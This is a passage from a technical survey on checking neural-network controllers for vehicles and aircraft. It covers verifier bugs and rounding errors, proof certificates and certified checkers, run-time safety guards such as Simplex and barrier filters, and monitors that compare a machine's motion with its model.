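The vancomycin and aircraft results both depend on a network verifier being correct, but verifiers are too large for a person to check by reading. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer put the size of these verifiers at more than 20,000 lines of code.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can settle every case. Published algorithms usually come with a proof of soundness, but that proof covers only the algorithm. The program that implements it can still contain bugs or round a number the wrong way.

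### How often verifiers have been wrong

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that analyse a network without a plant. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong answers in the main track for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, had one wrong answer and 3,164 correct ones. The wrong answers include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it, which may explain most of Agate's.

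The counts can also miss errors. Nobody knows the right answer to most competition problems in advance, so a false "verified" is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark avoids this by encoding 100 logical formulas with known answers as networks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote code to their instructions. The verifier, like the controller, can therefore come from an untrusted source.

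In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on claims known to be false. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on chosen inputs, and kept the 206 inputs that strong automated attacks failed to find. Each input refutes one claim about a network, so a verifier that accepts the claim must have a bug.

The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29 of the 206 false claims. Alpha-beta-CROWN accepted 10 in one configuration and 7 in another, and NeuralSAT accepted 10 and 4. The 2024 version of Marabou and a fourth tool, PyRAT, accepted none, though neither could analyse the networks behind 20 of the claims. The tools usually reached no verdict, so accepting none of the false claims is only weak evidence that a tool is sound.

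Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave wrong results because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which had a bug. In layers that average an image over small windows, it treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped. An engineer who ran both tools as a cross-check would have got the same false result from each. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool worked with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but did not find the exact cause.

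### Rounding in the verifier and on the vehicle

Most verifiers and most deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. A sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Rounding errors can cause even a complete verifier to give a wrong result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified it would not. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network that caused numerical errors in the optimisation program inside a complete verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) ran that network through eight verifier configurations,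 and three of them accepted a false claim about it.

Szász and colleagues' attack works even if the verifier has no errors. A verifier usually analyses a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the machine rounds its calculations. They altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that rounding changes its behaviour. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was sensitive to the order of additions. On one graphics processor, it classified 0.11% correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

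They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on four such networks, using 100 images for each. All ten configurations missed the fault that depended on precision, and all ten missed the hardest of the three that depended on order. Six also missed the second hardest, and none missed the easiest. (The hardest fault never appeared in any of the eight software and hardware settings that the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still report it, because it is very difficult to list every order of operations that a machine might use.)

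This problem matters because the aim is to accept a controller from a supplier nobody trusts. An engineer who trusts the supplier could reasonably ignore it, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like these. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem, because the network it checks still differs from the one on the vehicle.

One solution is to fix the precision and order of operations on the vehicle and have the verifier use the same ones. Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network. Another is to run the network in integer or fixed-point arithmetic, where addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number overflows. The Boolean-circuit docking controllers also avoid the problem, since a Boolean circuit does no rounding.

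If the order is unknown, the verifier can add an allowance for rounding. When a processor adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the total error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 250 products no larger than 1, this is less than 0.004. If the products can be as large as 10,000, it is about 37. A verifier that includes this allowance at every layer might still pass a network with moderate weights, but it could not pass one with a dangerous fault that only rounding triggers. (The formula assumes that the processor really does compute plain sums of products, which some fast methods for image networks do not.)

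Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is real. Earlier rounds of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could therefore prove a property, another could refute it, and the organisers could count both as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed program. If that output falls short by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

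### A proof that there is no counterexample

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking that none exists is harder. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a version of Marabou that outputs a proof when it finds no counterexample. The proof is a tree in which each branching point splits the problem into two cases, and each leaf contains a short list of numbers that proves its case is impossible.

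A single ReLU is enough to show how this works. Let f = ReLU(x), and suppose the claim is that f is at most 2 whenever x is at most 2. If the claim were false, some x would satisfy both

x ≤ 2
−f ≤ −2 − e

for some positive number e. The tree splits on the sign of x. If x ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs zero, so f ≤ 0. If x ≥ 0, it outputs x, so f − x ≤ 0. In each case, adding up inequalities gives a contradiction:

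| Case | Inequalities to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 and −f ≤ −2 − e | 0 ≤ −2 − e |
| x ≥ 0 | f − x ≤ 0, x ≤ 2 and −f ≤ −2 − e | 0 ≤ −e |

Both sums are false for every positive e, so there is no counterexample. (Marabou would need a specific value for e, such as 0.01, because it cannot handle strict inequalities.)

The inequalities usually have to be multiplied by suitable numbers before they cancel. Suppose the network outputs y = 3f and the claim is y ≤ 6. In the case x ≥ 0, the inequalities are y − 3f ≤ 0, f − x ≤ 0, x ≤ 2 and −y ≤ −6 − e. Multiplying them by 1, 3, 3 and 1 and adding the results gives 0 ≤ −e again.

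These multipliers are called a Farkas certificate, after a theorem which says that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when such multipliers exist. For inequalities written as Az ≤ b, with z standing for all the variables, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what a checker has to confirm about the multipliers λ:

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0

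The multipliers λ must not be negative, the variables must cancel, and the remaining constant on the right must be negative. It takes an optimisation program to find the multipliers, but only multiplication and addition to check them.

Suppose a rounding error leads Marabou to report that f is at most 1.9 whenever x is at most 2. No multipliers can refute the case x ≥ 0, because x = 2 and f = 2 satisfy every inequality in it. A correct checker therefore rejects any numbers Marabou puts in the leaf for that case, and it can identify the leaf that failed.

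The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every input. Without this check, a tree that left out the case x ≥ 0 would pass as a proof that f is at most 1, which is false at x = 2.

The main drawback of these proofs is their length. Each split can double the number of leaves, so a network with 30 undecided ReLUs could need about a billion leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that proofs can use a lot of memory even for small networks. No format is likely to fix this in general, because a method that kept every such proof short would settle a major open question in complexity theory by showing that NP = coNP.

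### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original proof checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have the same kinds of faults as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement written in the theorem prover Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic and lets users both run the checker and reason about the same code.

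If the checker accepts a tree, no values of the variables satisfy all the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints in the problem. This has been proved by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the proof uses the easy half of Farkas's theorem, by which valid multipliers rule out a solution. At a branching point, it shows that any solution to the whole problem would also solve one of the two cases.

The table gives average times per problem for two sets of benchmarks:

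| Benchmark | ReLUs | Proofs checked | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker was roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ one on the first set and 900 times slower on the second. It also took more than four times as long as the search that found the proofs. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing data in simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. They left out 50 proofs that were 5 megabytes or larger.

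They also switched off one of Marabou's important shortcuts, which tightens bounds on a function's output without splitting into cases. For example, if x ≤ 2, then ReLU(x) ≤ 2. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls such steps bound-tightening lemmas. Marabou needs them for larger networks. The Imandra checker can process them, but its soundness proof does not yet cover them. Marabou also cannot produce proofs for networks with curved functions such as tanh, including the docking network in the reachability competition.

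A user of the Imandra checker still has to trust Imandra and the code that reads Marabou's files. More importantly, the theorem starts from a list of equations and bounds, which another program translates from the network and the safety property. If that program made a mistake, the checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The misplaced brackets in Vehicle's Rocq file are an error of this kind. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the proof to cover the translation from languages such as Vehicle.

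### Proofs from faster verifiers

The leading verifiers, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, are faster than Marabou and use bound propagation with branch-and-bound instead. Duong and colleagues added proof output to alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Their proof is a tree that records only which ReLUs are on or off in each case, without multipliers. The checker uses an optimisation program to confirm that the case at each leaf is impossible.

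On 400 problems involving 16 networks, the checker certified 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs from the two faster tools. It was also faster than Marabou's own checker on hard problems. Across 54 problems that Marabou solved, the longest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's checker.

A draft of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* says the new checker is about 800 lines long. But the checker calls Gurobi, a far larger optimisation program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Marabou's developers also suspected Gurobi when their tool accepted false claims. The draft suggests using several optimisation programs to guard against errors. A stronger remedy would be to have Gurobi output Farkas multipliers for each leaf, convert them to fractions and check them exactly. The variables might then not cancel completely, but each has known bounds, so the checker could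 calculate how much the remaining terms matter.

The bounds themselves can also serve as a certificate. For an input z between −1 and 3, a verifier might use the line 0.75z + 0.75 as an upper bound on ReLU(z). Because the graph of ReLU never bends downwards, a checker only has to compare the two at the ends of the interval, where they are equal. Any line sz with s between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN searches for good values of s by gradient ascent, and nobody has to trust that search, because a poor choice within that range only loosens the bound.

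*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks certificates of this kind in the theorem prover Lean. It defines the network in Lean and uses that one definition to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates from outside tools. This shared definition addresses a problem that a checker for equations cannot detect. Engineers normally export a trained network to another file format before verifying it, and if the two versions differ, for example in how they pad image edges, the certificate is valid for the wrong network. TorchLean also includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic, so a theorem can refer to rounded numbers. The proofs do not cover code that runs on graphics processors.

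### Comparing the checkers

The table includes SMT solvers, the satisfiability solvers such as Z3 and dReal that earlier sections used to check Lyapunov and barrier functions.

| Checker | What must be correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point verifier, such as alpha-beta-CROWN | Some 20,000 lines of code, the libraries they call and the processor's rounding | Lowest for large networks, because a graphics processor can handle many cases at once |
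| SMT solver | The whole solver, including every shortcut in its search | Rises sharply with the number of variables, and graphics processors help little |
| Small checker that calls an optimisation program | About 800 lines of code, and Gurobi | At most 38 seconds on the 54 Marabou problems |
| Exact rational checker | A short program and its exact arithmetic, or Imandra if the program has a proof there | Needs a certificate; milliseconds for a quadratic docking certificate, about 25 seconds for an average Marabou proof in Imandra |
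| Theorem-prover kernel, such as Lean's | The kernel and the definitions in the theorem | Somebody, or some program, must supply a complete formal proof, and large calculations are slow |

The times come from different problems and computers, so they can be compared only roughly. In every row, the user also has to trust that the statement is the right one and that it describes the network on the vehicle.

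Exact checking is fast enough to run on every candidate when the controller is linear and has a quadratic certificate, as in proof-carrying evolution. For a neural network, it may be practical only at the end of development. Duong and colleagues suggest using the fastest settings while the network is still changing and switching later to settings that produce simpler proofs. The exact check then runs once on the final weights, and again only if someone retrains the network. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

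## Guarding an unverified policy at run time

Checking a network before deployment can take too long, and retraining it makes the result obsolete. An alternative is to leave the policy unverified and have a run-time monitor test each action the policy proposes. If an action fails, a simple verified fallback controller takes over. The Kaisar version of the braking car already worked this way, since it followed an outside proposal only when the obstacle was far enough away.

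Some human pilots fly with a guard of this kind. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16 fighters. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks the terrain and the aircraft's path. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. A guard for a neural network needs no information about the network's training, just as this system needs no model of how the pilot makes decisions.

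### Simplex, shields and filters

The arrangement goes back to the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to change control software safely while a system is running. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008) describes it as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

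The same idea works for ordinary software. A program can sort a list with an unverified routine, check the result, and call a slow verified routine if the result is wrong. The check can wait until the first routine has finished because nothing has used the list yet. But a car has already moved by the time its sensors show the effect of an acceleration, so its monitor has to predict that effect before the car accelerates.

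Later designs interfere less with the policy. Shielding usually means removing the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, although some researchers use the word for any guard that overrides actions. A barrier-function filter changes the proposed action as little as possible. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write it as an optimisation problem to solve at every step:

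minimise ‖u − u_p‖ over all actions u that satisfy the barrier conditions

where u_p is the policy's proposal. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, 42.5 m from the obstacle, and the policy wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds of that, the car could no longer stop in time. The guards respond differently:

| Guard | Response |
|---|---|
| Simplex | Brakes at the full 5 m/s² |
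| Shield, for a policy that can accelerate, coast or brake | Leaves only coasting and braking to choose from |
| Barrier-function filter | Reduces the acceleration to 1.2 m/s² |

In each case the car can still stop at the next decision.

### When the guard is certain to work

All of these guards rely on the same theorem. Let J be a set of states. The machine stays safe for all time, whatever the policy proposes, if

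1. it starts in J;
2. from every state in J, one period under the fallback is safe throughout and ends in J;
3. the monitor accepts an action only if one period under that action is safe throughout and ends in J.

The proof is by induction. Every period starts in J and ends in J, whether the machine takes the policy's action or the fallback's. For the braking car, J contains the states from which the car can still stop, and the fallback is full braking. The monitor uses the threshold from the section on control envelopes (42.8 m at 20 m/s).

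The monitor must therefore act before the last safe moment. Suppose it tests only whether the car could stop if it braked now. At 20 m/s, with the obstacle 40.5 m away, it lets the car accelerate because stopping takes 40 m. At the next decision, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 38.5 m left. The car brakes fully and still hits the obstacle at 4.8 m/s.

The period must also include any delay between the measurement and the brakes' response. If that adds another 0.1 seconds, the threshold rises to 45.7 m. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) covers the part of this delay due to computation time on spacecraft, where the policy and guard share a slow computer.

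The fallback must also work from every state that the monitor accepts. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s², while the monitor assumes 5. When the obstacle is 42.9 m away, the monitor lets the car accelerate. The car then needs 51 m to stop but has only 40.9 m, so it hits the obstacle at 9 m/s. This can happen even if the monitor's code has no errors, because its test assumes stronger braking than the fallback can deliver.

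### Deriving the monitor from a proof

An engineer who writes the monitor by hand may leave out a condition that the safety proof needs. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive it from the verified model instead. Their method asks whether the model's controller could have chosen the proposed action p. In dL this is the formula ⟨control⟩(a = p), which means that at least one run of the control program ends with the acceleration a equal to p. The car's control program was

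(?safe; a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (a := −B)

KeYmaera X removes the program piece by piece. Each choice becomes an "or", each test becomes an "and", and each assignment becomes a substitution. What remains is

(safe and −B ≤ p ≤ A) or (v = 0 and p = 0) or p = −B

This formula contains no programs or differential equations, so a computer can evaluate it with a little arithmetic. The full version also checks that the control software has not altered the values of d and v. ModelPlex proves that the monitor accepts only actions the verified model allows. Some derivations simplify the formula in ways that make it stricter, which can cause false alarms but cannot let an unsafe action through.

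Any margins in the model carry over to the monitor. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer include a disturbance that can add to the car's acceleration or weaken its braking. With a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s², their monitor would let the car in our example accelerate only if the obstacle were more than 47.6 m away.

The theorem certifies only the guard and the fallback, and only for the engineers' plant model. The policy remains unverified and might drive badly, or crash at once if someone switched the guard off. The guard's code must also match the theorem. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs from the dL model down to machine code. The resulting program takes proposals from an unverified controller and rejects those that fail the monitor. They tested it on commodity robot hardware.

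### Learning behind the guard

A guard can also protect a machine while the policy is still learning. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is dangerous on real hardware. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer introduced justified speculative control, which adds two ModelPlex monitors to any reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each step, it does the following:

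1. A model monitor checks whether the last movement agreed with the equations of motion. (The next section covers these monitors.)
2. If it did, the agent may choose only among actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If it did not, the agent may choose any action.
4. The agent carries out the action, observes the result and updates its policy.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the equations are accurate, the agent never enters an unsafe state, either during learning or when using the finished policy. The algorithm assumes that at least one action is always permitted, which is true for the braking car because it may always brake.

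Once the equations are wrong, the proof no longer supports the permitted actions either, so the third step is less reckless than it may seem. Fulton and Platzer add a reward for reducing the gap between the model's predictions and the observations. In their experiments, this led the agent back to states that the model described well, but it isn't guaranteed to do so. ModelPlex instead triggers the fallback at this point, and its guarantee holds if the real system's deviation from the model is bounded. On a real road, braking seems a better default than the third step.

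The experiments used a simple model of adaptive cruise control, and Fulton and Platzer call them preliminary. Where the model was accurate, the agent found safe policies faster with the monitors than without. Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains that the monitor gives immediate feedback on a single bad action, whereas an agent without one has to work out afterwards which of many actions caused a crash. He advises leaving the monitor on after training, because learning algorithms are hard to implement in a provably correct way.

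### Spacecraft docking and inspection

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to test how guards affect learning. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The guard enforced the same distance-dependent speed limit as the docking benchmark in the section on reachable sets.

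A guard can test an action in two ways. An explicit guard uses a formula for the safe set, such as the car's threshold. An implicit guard simulates the fallback from the state the action would lead to, and accepts the action if the simulation stays safe. This needs no formula but takes more computation. The pendulum's guard simulated up to 100 steps, or five seconds. Such a simulation meets the theorem's conditions only if it ends in a state from which the fallback is known to keep the system safe indefinitely.

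Some agents came to depend on the guard. The table shows how often agents trained with an implicit Simplex guard completed their task, averaged over ten training runs. In half the rows, training included a small penalty each time the guard intervened.

| Task | Penalty | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
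| Docking, two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Results varied widely between training runs with the same settings, so the differences between rows are only a rough guide. Across all the experiments, explicit Simplex guards worked best for training. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because the guards intervene only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more.

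*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) later applied the same combination to inspecting a spacecraft, using drones as stand-ins for the spacecraft. The policy was trained only in simulation.

### Flights on a modified F-16

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. After an upgrade in 2022, AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", which monitor over 200 limits and date from the late 1990s, stayed the same when machine learning was added. Keeping the guard fixed while the software it guards changes is close to the original purpose of Simplex.

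The final fallback on these flights was a human pilot. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) says that test pilots fly aboard so they can disengage the agent if necessary. Nobody can prove that even a skilled pilot will recover the aircraft from every state the monitor accepts.

Singletary and colleagues replaced the abrupt switch with a gradual one and tested it on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their fallback is a level 180-degree turn. The guard simulates this turn from the current state and computes a margin h, which is zero if the turn would only just respect the limits and end in a state known to be safe. It then sends the aircraft the command

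(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how close to the limits the guard takes effect. The pilot's command has a weight of 95% when βh is 3 and 63% when βh is 1. At h = 0, the fallback turn has full control and keeps the aircraft safe from there, so by their theorem the aircraft never leaves the safe set. The theorem assumes the blend changes continuously, but a computer updates it at intervals, so a strict guarantee would also need a margin for the sampling period, as the car's guarantee does.

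The guard passed all 14 test points over five flights, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. For example, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed towards each limit in turn. However, the g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the guard only capped the pilot's command at 4 g. That cap is enough in the simplified model but not on the real aircraft, whose response is more complicated.

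A human flew the aircraft in these tests. The guard would treat a neural network's commands the same way, but the published evidence for this aircraft comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related barrier-function filter on a detailed model of the X-62A, controlled by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning.

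### Checking a certificate just ahead of the machine

A guard can also use a learned certificate that nobody has managed to verify. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check a neural barrier function only in the region the machine could soon reach. Their monitor has no access to the policy and needs only the equations of motion and the limits on the controls.

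If the monitor observes the state every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds' warning, each check must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. The extra 2ε covers the time the check takes and the wait for the next result. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that needs five seconds' warning, the monitor has to look 5.2 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that under these conditions the monitor always gives its warning in time.

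One test of the monitor involved a satellite approaching another, a problem with six state variables. After two hours, a conventional verifier had neither proved nor disproved one certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. However, the theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average does not establish.

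Another certificate, with 16 layers, was known to be wrong. The monitor gave a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked four seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A faulty certificate can therefore still be useful in the parts of the state space where it holds. Checking further ahead gives the fallback more time but also includes more states that the satellite might never visit.

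The theorem covers only the warning, so the fallback may still come too late if the satellite is already close to leaving the certified region. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) presents an earlier method that monitors the policy and the certificate together and uses the violations it finds to repair both.

### What the guard costs

A guarded machine can be safe and still perform badly. Suppose the braking car starts at 20 m/s, 43 m from the obstacle, with a policy that always commands full acceleration. The monitor accepts the first proposal and rejects the next 38. After 3.8 seconds of full braking, the car is moving at 1.2 m/s with 33 cm left, and the monitor accepts one more proposal to accelerate. The car then brakes to a stop 4 mm from the obstacle. The theorem holds throughout, but the ride would be unpleasant for a passenger.

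Guards can also intervene too early. Singletary and colleagues found that their guard took effect relatively far above the altitude floor, and they suggest improving the fallback manoeuvre or adjusting the blend. A better fallback enlarges J, which gives the policy more room. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design fallbacks for linearised systems, giving each fallback the largest invariant region they can find. They also limit recovery time by requiring a Lyapunov function to fall by a set fraction at every step.

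The safety theorem holds however often control switches, because every period ends in J whichever controller was active. But switching can make the motion less smooth. When the F-16 pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and guard. Giving the guard more authority would have reduced this, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control. Switching can also stop a system from settling, even if each controller would stabilize it on its own. Adhikary and Dey therefore allow a switch between their fallbacks only if it preserves the required decrease in the Lyapunov function.

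A barrier-function filter may reach a point where no action satisfies its conditions. For example, if a filter for the car required only that d stay positive after the next period, it would allow full speed until the car was about two metres away, too close for any brakes to stop it in time. A filter built around a fallback avoids this problem because the fallback's action is always available and permitted.

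None of these guards ensures that the machine completes its task. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained without a penalty failed half the time even with the guard on. Mitsch suggests using a proof that the goal is reachable to measure progress, and rewarding the policy for progressing faster than the proof requires. This encourages completion but does not guarantee it. A guarantee is possible if the fallback provably reaches the goal from every state in J. The guard can then give the policy a time limit and switch permanently to the fallback when time runs out.

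Dependence on the guard does not affect the safety theorem either, but it leaves little protection if the guard fails. The penalty for interventions seems to reduce dependence but does not reliably prevent it. In two-dimensional docking, the penalised agents still did much worse with the guard off. Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a guard and penalising safety violations, which is possible only where crashes are harmless, as in a simulator. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), by contrast, policies trained without the guard performed worse on all three test systems. A developer who trains with a guard can at least switch it off in simulation to test how much of the finished policy's good behaviour depends on it.

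## Carrying the guarantee from the model to the machine

The proof for the braking car assumes that its brakes deliver 5 m/s². As the previous section showed, a car whose brakes deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road can obey its monitor and still hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to a car whose brakes are weaker than the proof assumes.

### Putting the error into the model

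Engineers can prove the theorem for a range of cars instead of one. For example, the 53 m threshold from the section on control envelopes relies on only 4 m/s² of braking, so it keeps the car safe on the wet road. The same method covers gusts, worn tyres or a heavy load, as long as the model includes a disturbance with a stated limit. A Lyapunov function that falls fast enough leaves similar room for error.

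The theorem then depends on the limit, which comes from measurements or engineering judgement. A cautious limit can make the car impractical. If the engineers also want to cover ice, on which the brakes might deliver 1 m/s², the threshold at 20 m/s becomes 206 m, and the car could hardly drive in traffic.

A limit on model error also covers only the kind of error it describes. Suppose the controller commands braking of 5 m/s² and the model allows the actual braking to be up to 1 m/s² weaker, but the brakes take a fifth of a second to respond. During that time the braking is 5 m/s² too weak, so the theorem does not apply, even if the brakes work perfectly afterwards.

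### Comparing the motion with the model

A model monitor checks whether a running machine moves as the model predicts. The strictest version compares each new measurement with the exact solution of the model's equations. No real machine would pass this test for long, because sensors and motors are never exact. Bohrer and colleagues, who built VeriPhy, therefore test only what the safety proof needs. For the braking car, they test the invariant d ≥ v²/(2B), with B = 5.

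On the wet road, this monitor warns too late. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 42.82 m from the obstacle, and accelerates for a tenth of a second, as its envelope allows. Its motion so far is consistent with the model. The car then brakes fully, and after another tenth of a second it is moving at 19.8 m/s with 38.8 m left, less than the 39.2 m the invariant requires. The monitor raises the alarm, but the fallback is full braking, which is already on, and the car needs 49 m to stop.

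An earlier hard stop could have revealed the problem. If the car brakes fully from 20 m/s with 100 m to spare, a monitor that compares speeds can detect within a tenth of a second that the car has slowed by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5. The car could then switch to the 53 m threshold. The looser monitor raises no alarm during this stop because the car never comes close to violating the invariant. Neither monitor would detect the problem during gentle braking, since wet brakes can still deliver 2 m/s² on command. A model monitor therefore helps only if the error shows up in the measurements early enough for the fallback to work.

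Many models predict probabilities instead of a single motion, so one surprising observation is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) treats the monitor as a gambler who bets against the model. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step. Each bet must be fair, meaning that the gambler cannot expect to gain if the model is right. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. By the inequality behind the supermartingale certificates, if the model is correct, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α, however long the machine runs.

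In their example, a robot on a windy line tries to move one cell to the right, and the model allows a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. One fair bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Under the model, the expected multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If the wind raises the success probability to 0.95, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per move on average. With α = 5%, the alarm is triggered when the wealth reaches 20, which takes about 67 moves on average.

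The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed errors. A monitor may never detect an error that its bets do not exploit, so Kurečka and colleagues average over many betting rules. They tested the method on 925 combinations of model and environment, and it generally detected errors faster than earlier monitors. It requires a finite list of possible observations, so an engineer would have to divide a car's continuous measurements into cells.

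Monitors also depend on sensors. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most monitoring tools that process streams of measurements ignore sensor uncertainty and can therefore give verdicts that seem more certain than they are.

### Bounding the error in the measured state

So far we have assumed that the car's distance and speed readings are exact. Suppose the distance reading may be off by 0.5 m and the speed reading by 0.2 m/s. When the speed reading is 20 m/s, the true speed could be 20.2 m/s, for which the threshold is 43.6 m. The distance reading must therefore be at least 44.1 m before the car may accelerate.

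This calculation is easy because the worst case is obviously that the car is faster and closer than it seems. But when a vehicle steers, the most dangerous error may change direction from one moment to the next. Lin and colleagues find that error with Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, the grid method from the section on reachable sets.

They write the controller's estimate of the state x as x + e, where e may take any value within stated limits. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure state, counted as negative inside the failure set. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the system reaches between time t and the end of the run at time T, if errors and disturbances are always as harmful as possible. The system is safe from every state where V is positive. This function satisfies

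min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, with V = l at time T

where H is the smallest value that ∇V·f(x, π(x + e), d) can take over all permitted errors e and disturbances d. Here f gives the equations of motion and π is the controller. The equation covers two cases. Either the worst is still to come, and V stays constant along the most harmful path, or the present moment is the closest approach to failure, and V equals l. A solver starts at time T and works backwards across a grid.

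For a simple controller, the solver can compute H exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use a network verifier to bound the outputs over all possible errors and then assume the worst output in that range. This may classify some safe states as unsafe.

One example is a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s and avoids obstacles. In the dark, its position error grows by up to 10 cm per second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses energy. The analysis gives the longest time the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and the rover switches its lights on before that time runs out.

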